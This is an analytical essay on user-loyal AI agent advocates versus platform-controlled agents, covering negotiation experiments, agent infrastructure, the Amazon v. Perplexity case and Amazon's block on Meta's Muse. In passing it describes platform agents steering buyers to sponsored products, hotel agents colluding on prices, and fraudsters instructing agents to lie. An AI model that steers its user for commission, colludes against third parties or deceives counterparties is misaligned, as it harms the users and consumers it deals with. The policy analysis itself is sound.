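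When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid between 1.1% and about 2% more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1. Sellers lost more by using weaker models, earning 7% to 14% less. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B also exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

Apply the 2% to the headphones from the earlier example and assume that they cost $100. The weaker agent loses the buyer $2, while the biased one lost her $8 by choosing the wrong pair. She is therefore $6 better off with the loyal agent, as long as its extra fees and trouble cost her less than that. In general, loyalty is worth having when

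share of purchases steered × loss from steering > price × loss of skill + extra fees and time

If there are no extra costs, the loyal agent is the better choice only when the platform's agent steers her in more than a quarter of such purchases. If the platform's agent steers her every time, the loyal agent can be up to 8% worse at haggling before it stops being the better choice. On a $1,000 laptop, a 2% loss from weaker haggling is $20, so steering would have to cost her more than $20 on average.

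These figures are only a rough guide. Zhu and colleagues based the 2% on 39 negotiations with an average payment of about $1.4 million, so it may not apply to a purchase as small as a pair of headphones. Many shops don't haggle, and there a weak negotiator loses nothing on price, although it may still choose the wrong product.

More recent models show a gap too. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had agents bargain over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, the buyer made an average profit of $607 with GPT-5.2 and $562 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, a difference of about 7%. Against a seller using GPT-5-mini, the figures were $824 and $655. These differences are shares of profit, so they can't be compared directly with the 2% of price.

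Liang and Xu also found that a strong model can bargain badly in a particular role. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to flagship models from OpenAI and Google. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the split depended most on how patient the researchers had told each side to be. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation that their experimental factors explained. A user who controls her agent can adjust such instructions, which might make up for some of the agent's lack of skill.

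### Misuse and failures among many agents

An agent that acts only for its user may harm other people. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. The bot is perfectly loyal to its user, but diners pay more, and the restaurant loses money if nobody turns up. They propose that agents disclose whom they represent, so that a restaurant could turn away a reseller and still accept a regular customer's agent. But a fraudster would instruct his agent to lie. He could also run a model without safety training, if he has the hardware and the skill.

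Kapoor and colleagues admit that advocates may embolden malicious users. They suggest defensive agents that detect and intercept harmful ones, but they mainly reply that advocates target the harms of platform agents and can't solve every problem. That reply is reasonable for crimes people could commit anyway with downloadable models. It is less convincing where a platform's controls now prevent abuse and a move to advocates would remove those controls.

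Agents could cause harm even if every user were honest. Suppose ten hotels each have an agent that tries to maximise the hotel's profit. The agents might all settle on high prices, which would benefit the hotels but make travellers pay more. Thousands of advocates built on the same model might also fall for the same fake review at once. Kapoor and colleagues say that advocates don't address such risks but don't necessarily make them worse, and they propose clearinghouses to detect collusion.

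Better agents could also lead to an arms race. In the haggling experiment, whatever one side gained on price, the other lost. If buyers and sellers both pay for stronger models, they may end up with roughly the prices they started with and a larger computing bill, but whichever side stops upgrading first risks getting worse prices.

### The claim of a "pareto improvement"

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless conclude that advocates, given suitable safety and governance frameworks, would be "a pareto improvement on the default trajectory". In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Taken strictly, the claim is false, because a loyal agent that saves the headphones buyer $8 also deprives the platform of its $12 commission and the sponsored seller of a sale. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect advocates to threaten the platforms' dominance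 and reduce their revenue. Some users who don't mind adverts might also be worse off, if adverts pay for services they now get free.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar may mean that advocates would reduce some risks without increasing any. This reading fits the passage, which compares kinds of risk rather than how different people would fare, but it conflicts with their admission about malicious users unless the safeguards work. A more modest claim would be that users would gain more than platforms would lose. That could well be true, but showing it would require estimates of both amounts, and they give neither.

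Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar could drop the claim without weakening their argument much. Competition authorities often stop companies from exploiting their market power, and hardly anyone thinks they should do so only when the companies lose nothing.

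## Models, standards and market rules that agent advocates would need

Kapoor and colleagues worry that user-controlled agents will depend on companies with good reasons to stop them, the owners of AI models and of the websites that agents visit. Premise 6 can't mean that such agents need government help to exist, because people already run OpenClaw on their own machines without a public AI model or a law that makes websites admit it.

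### Public models and computing power

A small company could build an advocate on a closed model by sending each request to OpenAI or Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this might work but call it "too fragile a foundation", because the model's owner could change its strategy. If OpenAI launched its own shopping agent, for example, it could raise the prices it charges the small company or cut off its access. Users would also have no way to check that the model was acting only for them.

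Open-weight models remove part of this risk, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But in 2025 the leading ones came mostly from Meta, Google, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kapoor and colleagues thought Meta's and Google's licences would probably forbid agents that drew revenue away from their platforms, and they pointed out that Chinese models are subject to the Communist Party's rules. A company can also stop releasing new models, in which case advocates built on the old ones would keep working but fall further behind.

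Smaller developers released open models too. Mistral's and Cohere's were relatively competitive. The non-profit institute AI2 released less capable models but also published its code and data. Kapoor and colleagues thought that the supply of open models was healthier than ever, but that access to the most capable ones still depended on decisions by company executives and the Chinese leadership.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to build public models alongside commercial ones. Switzerland has done this on a modest scale. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, has about a trillion but uses only a small fraction of them at a time.

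The main objection to publicly funded models is cost. A government would have to keep paying for new models to stay near the frontier, and as long as companies keep releasing good open models, taxpayers would get little for the money except insurance against those releases stopping. That insurance might still be worth buying, and a public model wouldn't have to be the best in the world to handle tasks like booking a train. Government funding also makes political control more likely, though publishing the weights would limit it.

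Advocates also need computers to run on. Kapoor and colleagues expected phones and laptops to be too weak for this for some time, so they wanted affordable computing power as well as public models. If people rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, they will again depend on a platform company.

### How two agents would complete a purchase

Suppose a buyer's agent finds a $100 pair of headphones at a small shop that has its own agent. On Amazon, the marketplace would vouch for both sides and handle any dispute. Here the two agents have no prior relationship and no marketplace between them, so Kapoor and colleagues propose three pieces of infrastructure to fill those roles.

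The agents would begin by exchanging *credentials*. These would describe each agent's underlying model, capabilities and tools. An identifier, probably anonymised, would link the agent to a person or company that others could hold to account. A credential could also certify that an agent owes its user a fiduciary duty.

Agents would then negotiate through a *communication protocol*, a shared format for offers, questions and acceptances. They can talk in ordinary language, but a fixed format is likely to be more efficient. An open protocol would also let a small developer's agent deal with a large company's. Users could tell their agents to deal only with agents that have credentials, which would give everyone else a reason to get credentials.

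The payment and the agreed terms would pass through a *clearinghouse*, an independent service that checks transactions for fraud, collusion and hidden instructions. If the headphones never arrived, the buyer could complain to the clearinghouse, which would have a record of the deal and could trace the seller.

Protocols are the most advanced of the three. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents work with each other. Both companies sell agents, but neither owns its protocol outright any longer, because both protocols moved during 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Neither the protocols nor the NIST initiative requires a large shop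 to respond to a small developer's agent.

Kapoor and colleagues argue in a footnote that clearinghouses wouldn't become platforms themselves, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would perform only one. This doesn't fit their own account of power, which doesn't depend on bundling. In that account, a go-between has arbitrary power when people depend on each other and can deal only through it. Card networks perform a fairly narrow function, yet shops find it hard to refuse their fees and rules. A clearinghouse would also have two of the four features of platform power, surveillance and rule-making, because it would see every purchase and could shut an agent out of the market.

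A clearinghouse would at least have no products to rank and no news feed to fill, so it would have fewer ways to steer people than a platform has. Whether it could exploit them depends mainly on who owns it and whether agents can switch to another. Several competing clearinghouses would be safer than one, as long as agents using different clearinghouses could trade with each other.

### A duty to admit agents

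Credentials and protocols are of little use if websites refuse to serve agent advocates. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to restrict advocates in every way they can, and suggest that regulators forbid platforms from blocking agents on the pages people use. Regulators might also require platforms to offer "appropriately authorized agents" an API, which lets software connect directly. An API is faster and more reliable than clicking through pages designed for humans, but the platform has to build and maintain it.

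They compare this with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic without favouring particular services. In both cases, without such a rule, a company that controls access could decide which of its rivals its customers may use. The comparison is weaker where the platform is also a shop. An internet provider only carries an order between two other parties, but Amazon is often the seller and has to deal with stolen cards and disputed refunds, so it has more reason to care who or what is placing the order.

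*Data portability*, the right to take your data to another service, would make it easier to switch agents. After three years with Muse, a user could export her conversations and give them to a rival agent, which could read them in minutes. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore applying existing portability laws to agents from the start. It's less clear whether those laws would cover the conclusions an agent has drawn about its user, which may be the most useful information for a rival.

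### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

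Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

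On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. She thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). About a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

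Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with adverts (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Civil liberties groups supported a narrow reading of the hacking laws, and warned in a brief that Amazon's reading would discourage public-interest journalism and research (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

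On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. Their decision depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) set out step by step:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The assistant follows them in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

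Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The federal act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and classed the assistant as a tool. They also feared that Amazon's reading of the act could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not find the best price or product, but the judges thought this was weak evidence of harm. According to Cooley, they also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

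Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

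#### What the decision leaves open

The judges limited their decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Their ruling came early in the case and concerned two computer-crime laws and an assistant that works through the user's own browser. They did not order Amazon to admit agents, and said it could still regulate access through its terms of service.

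Those terms may be enough for Amazon to win. The data company hiQ Labs persuaded the same appeals court in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking. But a lower court then found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. Amazon might also sue its own customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks what legal position users are in if they are the ones accessing the site.

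Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar think an advocate could run either on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. The ruling suits the first option, because the agent would contact Amazon from the user's machine, as Comet does. An agent in the cloud would contact Amazon from a server, and the judges left open whether its operator could be liable. The operator might be liable even if the agent were entirely loyal to its user.

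Comet's assistant probably isn't an advocate. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant acts on the user's instructions but can't work without instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity receives the screenshots and decides how the assistant chooses between products. The judges asked who was entering Amazon's computers. The answer doesn't determine who controls the agent, and nobody had to prove in court that the assistant serves only its user.

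### Amazon's block on Muse and the case for exclusion

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms the shoppers had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship.

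Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data, and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

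Shops do need to protect accounts, and automated orders can make fraud harder to spot because a shop can no longer treat non-human behaviour as a warning sign. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, because one reason to have an agent is to avoid a shop's recommendations.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar are closer to Amazon than to Perplexity on identification. They write that "you cannot govern what you cannot identify", and the credentials they propose would require every agent to identify itself. If governments introduced these credentials without also requiring platforms to admit agents, platforms could block agents more easily.

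A duty to admit every agent would have a different drawback, because it would also let in Meta's Muse. Amazon's power to block agents protects its own position, but it also stops Meta from becoming the place where people shop. Regulators could limit the duty to agents with a loyalty credential. Meta would then have to accept a fiduciary duty to Muse's users or negotiate with each shop for access.

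Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms in October 2025 to exclude general-purpose AI assistants, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. The case concerns whether rival assistants can reach people through WhatsApp, so a win for the rivals wouldn't entitle an agent to act inside a user's account on a shop's website.

### Who should decide whether an agent may enter

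In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use economic theory to ask who should make this decision. They define a delegation right as a user's right to have an agent do anything she may already do in her account, but nothing more. She can revoke the delegation at any time. The right does not entitle her to an API, so it corresponds to the milder of the two access rules.

Their model has a user, an agent maker and a platform. Before they bargain over the gains, the user sets up her preferences, the agent maker adapts the agent to the site, and the platform improves security. They can't contract for these investments in advance because nobody knows how agents and websites will change. So once the others have invested, a party that can block the deal can demand a larger share. Economists call this hold-up, and people who expect it invest less.

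Zhang and Xu divide the gains among the three parties by the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over the six orders in which the three could join one at a time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent on a shopping site would create gains of $60 and that adapting it to the site costs its maker $24. If the platform can refuse entry, there are no gains until all three parties have joined. Each party is last in a third of the orders in which they could join, so each gets $20, and the agent maker won't spend $24 to earn $20.

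Now suppose that the user has a right to send the agent, and that she and the agent maker can get $48 of the gains without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds $12 only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so it gets $4. The other two get $28 each, and adapting the agent is profitable.

But suppose the agent also causes $40 of harm to other customers, for example by leaking their data, and a $3 precaution would prevent it. If the agent maker bears only $2 of the harm, it will skip the precaution.

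| Who decides | Agent maker's share | What the agent maker does | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $20 | Doesn't adapt the agent | $0 |
| User | $28 | Adapts the agent, skips the precaution | −$4 |
| User, if the agent has a certificate | $28 | Adapts the agent and takes the precaution | $33 |

In this example, platform control is better than an unconditional right for users, because having no agent is better than having a harmful one. Without the $40 of harm, user control would produce a gain of $36. In general, Zhang and Xu find that user control does better when users and agent makers contribute most of the value, while platform control does better when the main concerns are security, identity or the privacy of third parties. On a social network, for instance, an agent that reads its user's messages also reads those of friends who never agreed to it.

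They favour the arrangement in the last row, which they call certified delegation. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could exclude any agent that failed the test. This is one possible meaning of "appropriately authorized agents" in the 2025 paper. The simulations behind the proposal are illustrative and use assumed values, so they can't show how large the gains would be on a real site. Certification could also hurt the developers it should help, because a volunteer project like OpenClaw might not be able to afford a demanding audit that Meta could easily pay for. Platforms would also have an interest in making the test expensive.

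### Other kinds of regulation and past failures

Kapoor and colleagues consider four other approaches, which could work alongside advocates or without them:

- *AI regulation* could ban the worst surveillance and manipulation, as the European Union's AI Act does in part.
- *Platform regulation* could stop large platforms from controlling agents in sensitive areas such as banking and healthcare, or require outside audits.
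- *Privacy law* could restrict the use of personal data to train and run agents.
- *Antitrust law* could limit how far one company may combine chips, cloud computing, models and consumer products.

Some of these would address the harms more directly than advocates do. A law against agents taking commissions from sellers, for instance, would remove the incentive for the biased agent in the headphones example to choose the wrong pair, no matter who controlled it.

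Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's main doubt about regulation is political. They focus on the United States, where they think a law like the AI Act is highly unlikely and where the government has mostly avoided regulating platforms. Their own programme has the same problem, because requiring platforms to admit agents is platform regulation, and American courts and regulators have not imposed such a duty. Public models would also need funding from Congress.

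"Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents" discusses past failures of decentralisation and cites a critical 2012 study of systems meant to give people control of their own data. Community-run bulletin boards also lost out to centralised internet providers, and large platforms came to dominate the open internet. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect agents to do better partly because developers can build them without the platforms' cooperation.

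Perplexity's experience supports this only in part. It built its assistant without Amazon's consent and, according to Amazon's complaint, got around the barrier within a day. It has since spent more than a year in a dispute with Amazon and still has to defend the contract claims. A small developer capable of building an advocate may not be able to afford such a lawsuit.
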